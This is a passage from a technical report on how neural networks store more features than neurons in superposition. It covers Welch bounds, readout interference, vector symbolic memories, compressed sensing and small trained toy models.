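Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive it from a limit on the total. Put the overlaps of all M directions into a square table with M rows and M columns. Each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to M. Because the directions lie in n dimensions, the table, treated as a matrix, has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, and these also add up to M. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the n eigenvalues are equal, at M/n each, which makes it n × (M/n)² = M²/n. Subtracting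 the M ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least

M²/n − M = M(M − n)/n,

counting each pair twice. There are M(M − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than their average. Dividing by M(M − 1) and taking the square root gives the Welch bound.

For the four directions on three neurons, the bound is √(1/9) = 1/3, which equals their overlap, so no other arrangement could reduce the worst interference. For 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions, the bound is 0.03122, and the largest overlap in the Kerdock design is 0.03125. When M is much larger than n, the bound is close to 1/√n, which is also the standard deviation of the overlap between random directions. Therefore, even in the best arrangement, the worst overlap can't be much smaller than the typical overlap in a random one.

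Choosing directions by design rather than at random hardly reduces their total squared overlap, but it spreads the overlap more evenly, which reduces it for the worst pairs. For 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the total is at least 462,000, or 21 for each direction. Random directions average about 484,000, less than 5 per cent above the minimum.

A set of directions can have the lowest possible total squared overlap and still overlap unevenly. Shi and colleagues give the example of five directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The total squared overlap is 7.5, the minimum, but neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by 0.81 in absolute value. The Welch bound for five directions in a plane is 0.61. Only sets in which every pair overlaps equally can meet the Welch bound, and those that do are called equiangular tight frames. Ivanitskiy,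 Jasper and colleagues (2026) study them as a model for feature directions in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

For a million directions in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.03 and the random construction guarantees 0.24, so the largest overlap in the best possible arrangement is between these values. Welch also derived stronger limits for very large numbers of directions from higher powers of the overlaps. For a billion directions, these raise the lower bound from 0.032 to 0.041, still far below the 0.29 that random directions guarantee.

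### Different directions for storing and reading

These limits apply to interference only if the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it, but it can read along other directions. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout weights and another feature's storage direction. Suppose two neurons store "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. A readout with weights (1, −4/3) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and one with weights (0, 5/3) returns 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy", so neither feature interferes with the other.

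Garg and colleagues extend this to more features than neurons. They start from nearly perpendicular directions, then add one large shared pattern to all the storage directions and a different one to all the readouts. The two patterns are nearly perpendicular to each other, so interference stays low. The storage directions can then overlap by 0.9 with one another and still carry exponentially many readable features. Adding the patterns makes the vectors longer, about 3.2 times their original length in this case. If storage directions and readouts must both have length 1, the features can be read accurately only when the storage directions are nearly perpendicular. A large overlap between two storage directions in a trained network therefore does not prove that the features interfere, unless their readouts are also known.

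### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma proves

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, also leads to exponentially many directions. For any M points in a space of any dimension, there is a linear map into n dimensions that changes every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as long as n is at least a constant times log M / ε².

To apply it to features, we start with M perpendicular vectors of length 1 in M dimensions, one for each feature, plus the origin. After the mapping, each vector has a squared length between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the squared distance between any two is between 2(1 − ε) and 2(1 + ε). The dot product of two vectors is half the sum of their squared lengths minus half the squared distance between them, so here its size is at most 2ε. This gives the same exponential growth as the coin-toss argument, with different constants.

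The lemma is about pairs of points, but an activation vector is usually a sum of several directions. With a tolerance of 0.2, if five active features each overlap an inactive sixth by 0.2, the sixth gets a reading of 1, as if it were active. Different pairs of features can even have the same sum. In the four-neuron design, the directions (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 add up to (√2, 0, 0, 0), and so do (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2. No readout could tell which pair was active, although no two of these directions are closer than 60 degrees. Garg and colleagues therefore call the lemma only "suggestive" about how many features a layer can store.

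The lemma can cover sums of features if each combination is treated as a separate point, but choosing five features from 22,000 already gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Keeping all those points apart would make the combinations distinguishable in principle, but it would not provide a simple way to read out which features each one contains.

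## Reading concepts back when several are active at once

Nearly perpendicular directions are useful only if a network can tell which of them make up a given activation vector. If the readout uses each feature's own direction and all directions have length 1, the reading for feature i is

reading of i = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. With k features active, an inactive feature picks up k interference terms and an active one picks up k − 1. How many neurons the layer needs depends mostly on whether these terms cancel or add up.

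### A typical input

Suppose M = 10,000 features have random directions across n neurons, with weights of ±1/√n, and k = 50 of them are active with strength 1. The overlap between two directions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The interference on an inactive feature is the sum of its overlaps with the k active ones, so its standard deviation is √(k/n). With 1,000 neurons this is √0.05, or about 0.22.

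Active features read about 1 and inactive ones about 0, so an obvious rule is to count a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5. For an inactive feature, this threshold is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, and readings exceed it 1.27 per cent of the time. With 9,950 inactive features, the rule wrongly counts about 126 of them as active, in addition to the 50 active features.

| Neurons | Standard deviation of interference | False alarms per input | Misses per input |
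|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 126 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons only halves the interference, but it reduces false alarms more than 3,000-fold, because large deviations quickly become rare as the interference shrinks. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms much less. With 1,000 neurons and a threshold of 0.8, the readout still produces about 2 false alarms per input, and it misses about 9 of the 50 active features.

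The general rule takes three steps:

1. The interference on an inactive feature is a sum of n × k random signs, each divided by n. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds 0.5 with probability at most e^(−n/(8k)).
2. With M features, the expected number of false alarms is at most M × e^(−n/(8k)).
3. Setting this equal to a chosen level P gives n = 8k × ln(M/P).

For 10,000 features, 50 active at once and P = 0.04, the rule gives about 4,970 neurons, a quarter more than the table because Hoeffding's inequality is only an upper bound. Multiplying the number of features by 100 raises this to 6,810 neurons, and doubling the number of active features instead raises it to 9,940. The number of neurons therefore grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of M. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's symbol memories followed the same rule, with a constant of 2.72 instead of 8.

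This derivation fixes the active features and then draws the directions at random, whereas in a trained network the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a similar rule holds in that setting. In their model, each feature is active independently with probability k/M, and the readout subtracts a threshold from each reading and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the total squared overlap is as low as possible and the largest overlap is much smaller than 1/log M, the readout finds exactly the right set of features with high probability, for k up to the order of n/log M. Independence is a strong assumption for language, where a text that mentions Paris is more likely than most to mention France.

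### Memories that add up random vectors

Researchers who model cognition have long stored information as sums of random vectors, in systems they call vector symbolic architectures. Kanerva, in *Fully Distributed Representation*, gave the example of a record with three fields: the name is Pat, the sex is male and the age is 66. The memory stores the record as follows:

1. Each of the six words (name, Pat, sex, male, age and 66) gets its own random string of 10,000 bits.
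2. To bind "name" to "Pat", the memory compares their strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The result resembles neither string.
3. The three bound pairs then vote on each bit of the record, and the majority wins.

A bit of the record differs from the same bit of one pair only if the other two pairs both have the opposite value there, which has probability 1/4. The record therefore differs from each pair in about 25 per cent of bits. Two unrelated strings differ in 50 per cent of bits on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the record is 50 standard deviations closer to each pair than expected by chance.

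Comparing the record with "name" in the same bit-by-bit way undoes the first binding and gives a string that differs from "Pat" in 25 per cent of bits. Searching a clean-up memory, which is a list of all known strings, for the closest match then recovers "Pat". The other two pairs only add noise, because their traces match nothing on the list. Binding also preserves which value belongs to which field, because "name is Pat" has its own pattern without needing a dedicated neuron.

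The more parts a record has, the less each part resembles it. In a record of K parts, the expected fraction of bits that differ between a part and the record is about 0.5 − 0.4/√(K − 0.44), which is 44.4 per cent for 51 parts. That is still 11 standard deviations below the 50 per cent expected by chance, but Kanerva warned that reading out fields becomes unreliable when a record has too many of them.

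Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved a general version of the rule. They considered a memory that adds up k random sign vectors from a vocabulary of M. Testing which symbols it contains, with a probability P of any error, takes on the order of k log(M/P) neurons. The order is the same if each neuron's total is rounded to +1 or −1, as in Kanerva's majority vote. For large k, rounding requires about 57 per cent more neurons for the same reliability, since the resemblance formula implies that it reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a fifth.

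The sum must be rounded only after all the symbols have been added, though. If it is rounded after each addition, the first of r symbols agrees with the result on a fraction 1/2 + 1/2ʳ of neurons. For ten symbols this is 50.1 per cent, barely better than chance. Comparing two sums is also harder than testing for one symbol. Clarkson and colleagues guarantee an exact count of the symbols two stored sets share when the width is proportional to the product of the set sizes, again times a logarithm. For two sets of 50, that product is 2,500.

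Some questions are easier than listing every active feature. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that store a sequence as one sum, with a different random key for each position. To find the symbol at a given position, the readout picks the one with the highest reading, so it needs no fixed threshold. Their formula for its accuracy is

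∫ φ(h) × Φ(h + s)^(M−1) dh,

where φ is the bell curve, Φ is the probability of falling below a given point on it, and s is the gap between the right symbol's average reading and a wrong one's, in standard deviations. In a plain sum of k symbols, s is about √(n/k). For 50 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, this gives about 72 per cent accuracy with 1,000 neurons, and about one error in a million with 4,000. Frady and colleagues also found that, for a fixed high accuracy, s² grows linearly with log M. As s² is n/k, this is again the rule that n grows as k log M.

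In two experiments, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020, *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*) found upper limits on the number of concepts one vector can effectively store. These limits depended only on the number of dimensions. The formulas also include the size of the vocabulary, but its effect is small because it enters through a logarithm.

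### Exact results in one and two dimensions

Shi and colleagues worked out the smallest possible case by hand. Two features share a single neuron, one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. Each is either 0 or 1, and is active independently with probability p. The neuron's value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the readout returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they then cancel and it reports neither. This happens with probability p², while the variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The readout therefore explains a fraction

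1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

of each feature's variance, which is 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

A linear readout of h explains at most half of the variance in the first feature. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with the first feature is v. The squared correlation is therefore v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2, whatever p is. Half of the variance in h comes from the other feature, and a weighted sum cannot remove it.

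Even with ReLU, sharing the neuron is not always worthwhile. Sharing gives a total squared error of 2p², while giving the neuron to one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives p, so sharing is better if p is below 1/2. Guessing the dropped feature's average instead of 0 lowers the error without sharing to p(1 − p), and sharing is then better only if p is below 1/3.

The limit of one half is a case of a more general one. Shi and colleagues show that when features are independent and have equal variance, a linear readout can explain at most a fraction n/M of their variance on average, however sparse they are. With 4,000 neurons and 10,000 features, that is 40 per cent. Yet the same layer with a threshold made only 0.04 false alarms per input in the earlier table.

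These results are compatible because they use different measures of error. A feature that is active 0.5 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.005. Interference with a standard deviation of 0.11 has a mean square of 0.0125, so the raw readings have a higher mean squared error than always guessing the average. Most of that error comes from small false readings on thousands of inactive features, which a threshold removes. A poor score for a linear readout therefore does not show that a feature is missing from a layer.

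With three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, ReLU makes the readout exact when only one feature is active. Each pair of directions overlaps by −1/2, so if two features are active with strengths a and b, their readings are a − b/2 and b − a/2. Two equally strong features are therefore each read at half their true strength, and a feature half as strong as the other has a reading of zero.

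Every strength can still be recovered exactly from the three readings if no strength is negative and at most two features are active. This is done by subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying the results by 2/3. For example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 give readings of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Subtracting −1.5 from each reading gives 3, 1.5 and 0, and multiplying by 2/3 gives 2, 1 and 0.

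When all three features are active, no readout can recover their strengths from the activation vector. The features' contributions cancel when their strengths are equal, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the vector unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation vector as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

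If strengths can be negative, even two active features are ambiguous, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) give the same vector. In general, two combinations of k features can differ in up to 2k features. A layer can distinguish all such combinations only if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least 2k neurons.

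### When every combination has to work

The rule n ≈ 8k ln(M/P) allows rare failures. Under a stricter standard, the readout must succeed on every input with at most k active features. The number of neurons needed then depends on the type of readout.

| Readout | Inputs on which it succeeds | Number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on each reading | almost all random sets of k features | order k log M is enough |
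| One linear readout | every set of at most k features | order k² log M is enough; at least order (k²/log k) × log(M/k) |
| Sparse optimisation | every set of at most k features | order k log(M/k) is enough |

The last row comes from compressed sensing, a field that grew out of results published by Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho in 2006. When M is larger than n, many combinations of feature values could produce the same activation vector. Sparse optimisation selects the combination whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This recovers every k-sparse input exactly if, whenever only a few features are active, the activation vector has roughly the same length as the vector of feature values. This condition is called restricted isometry, and suitable random directions meet it. The factor k log(M/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible sets of k features, so the number of neurons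 grows with the logarithm of the number of things to distinguish, as in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

The middle row is the main result of Garg and colleagues. It covers feature values between −1 and 1 and requires every reading to be within a fixed tolerance ε of the true value. The upper bound has a short proof. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features cause interference of at most k × ε/k = ε. Random directions meet this condition once n reaches 4k² ln(M)/ε², according to the formula for packing nearly perpendicular directions.

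The lower bound is harder, because it has to rule out every possible pair of storage directions and readouts. The proof supposes that n is too small and constructs an input on which the readout fails:

1. Make a table with a row for each feature's readout and a column for each feature's storage direction, and fill it with their dot products. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, or the readout would fail on a single active feature. Because everything lies in n dimensions, the rank of the table, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is at most n.
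2. Alon's limit on nearly perpendicular directions also applies to this table: with a diagonal close to 1 and only small entries elsewhere, its rank must be high. If n is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore be larger than ε/k. The same is true of the smaller table for any group of about M/(4k) features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes.
3. Draw a line between every two features that interfere. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that there must be many lines if every group of this size contains at least one. Some readout must then pick up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features.
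4. At least k of these 2k interference terms have the same sign. Activating those k features gives a total interference above ε, so the readout fails.

The proof requires M to be larger than 5k³/ε². For k = 50 and a tolerance of 1/2, this means more than 2.5 million features, so the lower bound does not cover the example with 10,000 features. Shi and colleagues state the bound for a narrower range, with ε below 1/2 and k at most on the order of log M.

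### Why the worst case costs k²

On a typical input, the k interference terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is about √(k/n). Keeping this total below a fixed level takes n proportional to k. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the total is at least of order k/√n, so staying below the same level takes n proportional to k². The required n also grows with log M because, among many features, some overlaps or totals are unusually large.

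With 10,000 random directions on 1,000 neurons, the 50 features that overlap most with a given feature, such as "is in French", have an average overlap of about 0.09 with it. When all 50 are active, they add up to a false reading of about 4.6, while the interference from 50 random features has a standard deviation of only 0.22. The five most overlapping features are usually enough to cause a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A random input is extremely unlikely to contain those five, but real inputs are not random, so the risk of false alarms in a trained network depends on whether the features that overlap most also tend to occur together.

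A guarantee that holds for every input can require so many neurons that sharing them is pointless. With 50 active features and a tolerance of 1/2, the random construction needs 368,000 neurons for 10,000 features, while a local code needs only 10,000. The random construction uses fewer neurons than a local code only above about 530,000 features. Designed directions need far fewer neurons. The Kerdock construction, with 16,384 neurons, gives 134 million directions that overlap by at most 1/128. Any 50 active features then cause interference of at most 50/128, or 0.39, so a threshold of 0.5 always works if features are either 0 or 1. The random construction would need about 750,000 neurons for that many features.

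Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test of how many such on/off features a given set of directions can handle on every input. For directions of length 1 that also serve as the readouts, the test works as follows:

1. The worst false alarm for a feature comes from activating the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it.
2. The worst miss comes from activating the feature itself together with the k − 1 features that have the largest negative overlaps with it.
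3. A threshold can separate active from inactive readings only if the k positive overlaps in the first step and the sizes of the k − 1 negative overlaps in the second add up to less than 1.

When the directions in the three-neuron code from the start of the report are scaled to length 1, the overlap between any two of them is −1/3. No overlap is positive, and (k − 1)/3 is below 1 for up to k = 3 active features, so the code can read back any three of its four features at once, but not all four. Checking this condition only requires sorting the overlaps, whereas restricted isometry is hard to verify for a particular set of directions.

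In an equiangular tight frame, every pair of directions overlaps by the same minimal amount. The largest number of active features that can be read back, k, is then about √n/2 when the number of directions, M, is much larger than the number of neurons, n. If 10,000 such directions existed for 1,000 neurons, any 17 active features could be read back. For random directions, the largest k is between order √(n/log M) and order √n with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

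These readouts already include a threshold and ReLU, so a simple nonlinearity does not remove the k² scaling. Garg and colleagues proved this more generally for on/off features when k is below √M. Adding a threshold and any increasing function to each linear reading leaves the same lower bound on the number of neurons, of order (k²/log k) × log(M/k). ReLU greatly improved the one-neuron example because it removed errors on inactive features, but it still acted on each reading separately.

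Sparse optimisation avoids the k² scaling by considering all the features together. In the French example, the 50 active features account for the whole activation vector, so sparse optimisation leaves French out, even though French's own reading is 4.6. However, the method requires solving an optimisation problem for every input, whereas a neuron in the next layer takes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer readout could gain.

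### Representation and accessibility

The gap between k and k² makes precise the distinction Garg and colleagues draw between linear representation and linear accessibility. A layer can store features as a plain sum, with enough information to recover every k-sparse input, and still have too few neurons for any linear readout to recover them all. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activation vector relies on linear representation, while training a linear readout to detect a feature relies on linear accessibility.

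The two tasks may also need different directions. In the earlier construction, all the storage directions share one large pattern and all the readouts share another. When the storage directions overlap one another by 0.9, each feature's storage direction is about 84 degrees from its own readout. Adding the storage vector of "is in French" to the activations raises the reading for French by about 1 and hardly changes any other reading. Adding its readout vector instead raises the reading for French by about 10 and every other reading by about 9, because of the pattern the readouts share.

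Sparse autoencoders also have two sets of weights, one for detecting each feature and one for rebuilding the activation vector. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which set holds the "true" directions. In their framework both are legitimate, since one reads the feature and the other stores it. A feature's two vectors have to point in nearly the same direction only if all the storage and readout vectors have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small.

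## Small trained networks: when they share neurons between features

The limits above describe the best that any arrangement of directions could achieve. A real network gets its directions from training, which changes the weights a little at a time to reduce an error. The trained network may fall well short of those limits, or may not share neurons between features at all. Researchers can check this most easily in small networks, because they create the data and so know every feature in it.

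### The family-tree network

Early demonstrations of distributed codes relied on patterns that the experimenter had picked. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, left the choice to training. His data were 104 facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and identical family trees. A fact consists of a person, one of 12 relationships such as "aunt", and the answer. Colin, for example, has two aunts, and the network has to name both. Its layers work as follows:

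1. The input has 24 units for the person and 12 for the relationship. One unit is on in each group, so the input gives no hint about which people resemble one another.
2. The 24 person units feed a group of 6 units, and the 12 relationship units feed another group of 6.
3. These 12 units feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6.
4. The last 6 units feed 24 output units, one for each person.

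All the network's information about the person in the question has to pass through six units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, it answered all 100 correctly, and Hinton inspected the weights into those six units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family, though neither generations nor branches were included in the facts. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had very similar patterns.

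None of the six units encoded the person's sex. Hinton explains that this information didn't help with the task, because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. Every aunt is a woman, for example, and one of the six relationship units did nothing but predict the answer's sex.

The network represents 24 people in six units through composition rather than superposition. Hinton identified three features in the person units (nationality, generation and branch), fewer than the number of units, and each person is a combination of their values. The network processes only one person at a time, and six units with just two levels each would have 64 patterns, enough to give each person a different one.

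Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it each time on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right the first time and three the second, though eight answers are a very small sample. Simple associations between people would have favored wrong answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the right one.

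After every update, Hinton reduced each weight by 0.2 per cent, a technique called weight decay, which keeps the sum of squared weights small. Sometimes two units then developed nearly the same weights, each half the size that a single unit would have needed. The squares of two weights of w/2 add up to w²/2, half the square of one weight of w. Training therefore spread the feature over two units because of weight decay, not because of a shortage of units.

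### Toy models that store more features than neurons

Elhage and colleagues took composition out of the problem. In their toy models of 2022 the features are independent, and the network has only to store M of them in n neurons, with n smaller than M, and then reproduce them. The activation vector a is again the sum of the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value xᵢ, and the readout is

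reading of i = ReLU(dᵢ · a + bᵢ)

Training sets the directions dᵢ and the biases bᵢ, which are constants added to the readings. The network uses the same direction to store a feature and to read it back. A direction can have any length. If its length is zero, the network has dropped the feature, and the bias lets the network output the feature's average every time.

In the training data each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, so k averages pM. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss, meaning the error that training reduces, is the sum over all features of

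Iᵢ × (xᵢ − reading of i)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much mistakes on feature i count. Elhage and colleagues varied p and the importances in networks of several sizes.

| Features, M | Neurons, n | What varied | What training produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | sparsity | two features kept, then four, then all five |
| 20 | 5 | sparsity, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the last | less important features share first |
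| 80 | 20 | sparsity, with a factor of 0.9 | the same pattern |
| 2 | 1 | sparsity and the importance of one feature | abrupt switches |
| 3 | 2 | sparsity and the importance of one feature | abrupt switches |
| 400 | 30 | sparsity, with equal importance | a few regular shapes |
| 6 | 2 | sparsity, with three correlated pairs | a hexagon, or merged pairs |
| 6 | 3 | two correlated sets of three | an octahedron |
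| 10 | 5 | sparsity, with ReLU on the n neurons too | neurons for one feature, then for several |

As a control, "Toy Models of Superposition" trained the same network without the ReLU. This version always represented the n most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were.

With the ReLU, the result depended heavily on sparsity. In the run with five features and two neurons, dense features gave the same result as the control. At p = 0.2, the network kept the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions. At p = 0.1, all five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

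Opposite directions work well because their interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it when only one of the two features is active. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, so an active feature also produces false positive readings for its neighbours. The network reduces these readings with slightly negative biases and compensates by making the directions a little longer. The arrangement fails mainly when several features are active at once. With five features at p = 0.1, about 33 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 8 per cent have more.

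### The switch between dropping, sharing and separating

Two features and one neuron leave three sensible arrangements: keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. With directions of length 1, and no bias in the shared case, the losses are

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first | I × (p/3 − p²/4) |
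| Keep only the second | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Share the neuron | (1 + I) × p²/6 |

The expression p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of a feature, which is the mean squared error from always guessing the feature's average. As with the on/off features earlier, sharing a neuron causes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The network then outputs zero for the weaker feature and too low a value for the stronger one. Both outputs are too low by the weaker feature's value, so each squared error averages 1/6, the average square of the smaller of two random values between 0 and 1.

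If the two features are equally important, sharing has the lowest loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, sharing has about a ninth of the loss of dropping a feature. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is best when p is below 0.16, and dropping the second feature is better above that.

Each loss changes smoothly with p and I, but the best arrangement switches suddenly where two loss curves cross. At that point the second feature's direction jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues found these jumps in both their calculations and trained networks. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01, trained ten networks at each setting, and averaged the results after discarding the worst. They found similar jumps with three features and two neurons, where the extra feature can also get a dimension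 to itself while the other two share the second dimension.

### Fractions of a dimension

To describe larger networks, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

Cᵢ = |dᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where |dᵢ| is the length of dᵢ and the sum includes feature i itself. If all directions have length 1, this is 1 divided by the total squared overlap of feature i with every feature, including an overlap of 1 with itself. A dropped feature gets 0.

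| Shape | Overlaps with the other features | Fraction for each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | none | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 | 2 |

The tetrahedron is the code with four features and three neurons from the start of the report. In every row the total equals the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. No arrangement can exceed this, a result that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, also proved. A short proof runs as follows:

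1. Put the dot products of all M directions into a square table. Row i contains dᵢ · dⱼ for every j, so Cᵢ is the square of the row's i-th entry divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries.
2. Because the directions lie in n dimensions, the rows of the table span a space of at most n dimensions. Let P be the matrix that projects onto this space.
3. Row i already lies in the space, so its i-th entry equals its dot product with the i-th column of P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that entry is at most the squared length of the column times the squared length of the row. Cᵢ is therefore at most the squared length of the column, which for a projection equals its i-th diagonal entry.
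4. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, so the fractions add up to at most n.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout. The half dimension that each feature has in an opposite pair is therefore the same limit of one half that applied to a linear readout of two features on one neuron, although a ReLU can recover more.

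In the run with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, most features took up about 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 or 3/8 of a dimension, or had been dropped. The fraction 3/8 corresponds to the square antiprism, which fits eight features into three dimensions. Opposite pairs, in which each feature takes up 1/2, were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Where five features shared three dimensions, three formed a triangle and the other two formed a pair perpendicular to it, so the two groups did not interfere with each other. Each feature therefore took up 2/3 or 1/2 of a dimension rather than 3/5. During training, features also jumped from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

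Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and that at least part of it was probably peculiar to their toy model. Differences between features distort the shapes. When they made the feature at one corner of a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

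These results concern dimensions more than individual neurons, because rotating all the directions together leaves the network's output unchanged. To give individual neurons a special role, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the n neurons and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 at each level of sparsity. As features became sparser, neurons that had served one feature began to serve several, and some networks contained both kinds. But the extra ReLU doesn't help networks store features, and the trained networks bypassed it where possible, for example by using positive biases to keep the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. They therefore turned to networks that compute absolute values, a task that requires the extra ReLU.

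### Why rare features are better candidates for sharing

Scherlis and colleagues treated the n available dimensions as a fixed total to divide among features, and asked how much each feature gains from a slightly larger share. If the gains shrink as a feature's share grows, it is best to give many features a small share each. If the gains increase, it is best to give some features a whole dimension and others none.

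They worked this out exactly for a network that squares the value of each of its n neurons and adds up the results, in order to compute v₁x₁² + … + v_M x_M². Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and κ is their fourth moment, the average of xᵢ⁴. The average loss is

(κ − 1) × Σ (|dᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 × Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first term penalises a feature whose direction has the wrong length, and the second penalises interference. A larger κ gives more weight to the first term, so the network tolerates more interference. Once each direction has its best length, the gain from a slightly larger fraction Cᵢ is

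2 × [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

If κ is above 3, the gain shrinks as Cᵢ grows, so features can share dimensions. If κ is below 3, the gain rises with Cᵢ, and every feature gets either a full dimension or none. If κ is exactly 3, the gain is constant.

Sparsity raises κ. If a feature is active with probability p and, when active, is equally likely to take any value in a symmetric range, then κ = 9/(5p), so sharing can begin when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.2, κ is 9 and the first small share of a dimension is worth 16 times as much as the last, whereas at p = 0.9, κ is 2 and the last small share is worth four times as much as the first.

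How much of a dimension a feature gets also depends on its importance. Suppose six features with κ = 9 share three neurons, and five of them have importance 1. The sixth gets nothing if its importance is below about 0.36, a fraction of a dimension if it is between about 0.36 and about 1.8, and its own dimension if it is higher. If its importance is above 2.5, it gets its own dimension however sparse the features are.

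The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic model, but networks with ReLU or the smoother GELU showed the same general pattern, with all-or-nothing choices for dense features and gradual sharing for sparse ones. The networks of Elhage and colleagues mostly split the space into perpendicular blocks of a few features each, whereas in the quadratic model all the sharing features formed one large block, so every rotation left each feature spread over many neurons. The number of features a polysemantic neuron mixes therefore depends on the task and the architecture as well as on sparsity.

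### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. A picture with fur probably also has ears and eyes. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with sets of features that were always active or inactive together, though each feature's strength varied separately. Where there was room, training put the features in a set at right angles. With less room, it placed them side by side, so that their interference was positive. With still less, it merged two correlated features into one direction that represented their sum and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

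A network that stored three correlated pairs of features in two neurons went through the last two stages. When the pairs were rarely active, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the pairs became active more often, the partners merged. Another network stored two sets of three features in three neurons, and the features in each set were always active together. Training often arranged the features as the corners of an octahedron, with opposite corners from different sets, so features in the same set did not interfere with each other.

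Overlap between correlated features can help. Suppose two features are nearly always active together at equal strength. If their directions have a squared length of 2/3 and a dot product of 1/3, then when both are active, each feature contributes 2/3 of its strength to its own reading and gets the other 1/3 from its partner, so both readings are correct. The squared lengths add up to 4/3, compared with 2 for perpendicular directions, and weight decay pushes training toward the smaller total. However, the overlap causes an error whenever one of the two features appears alone.

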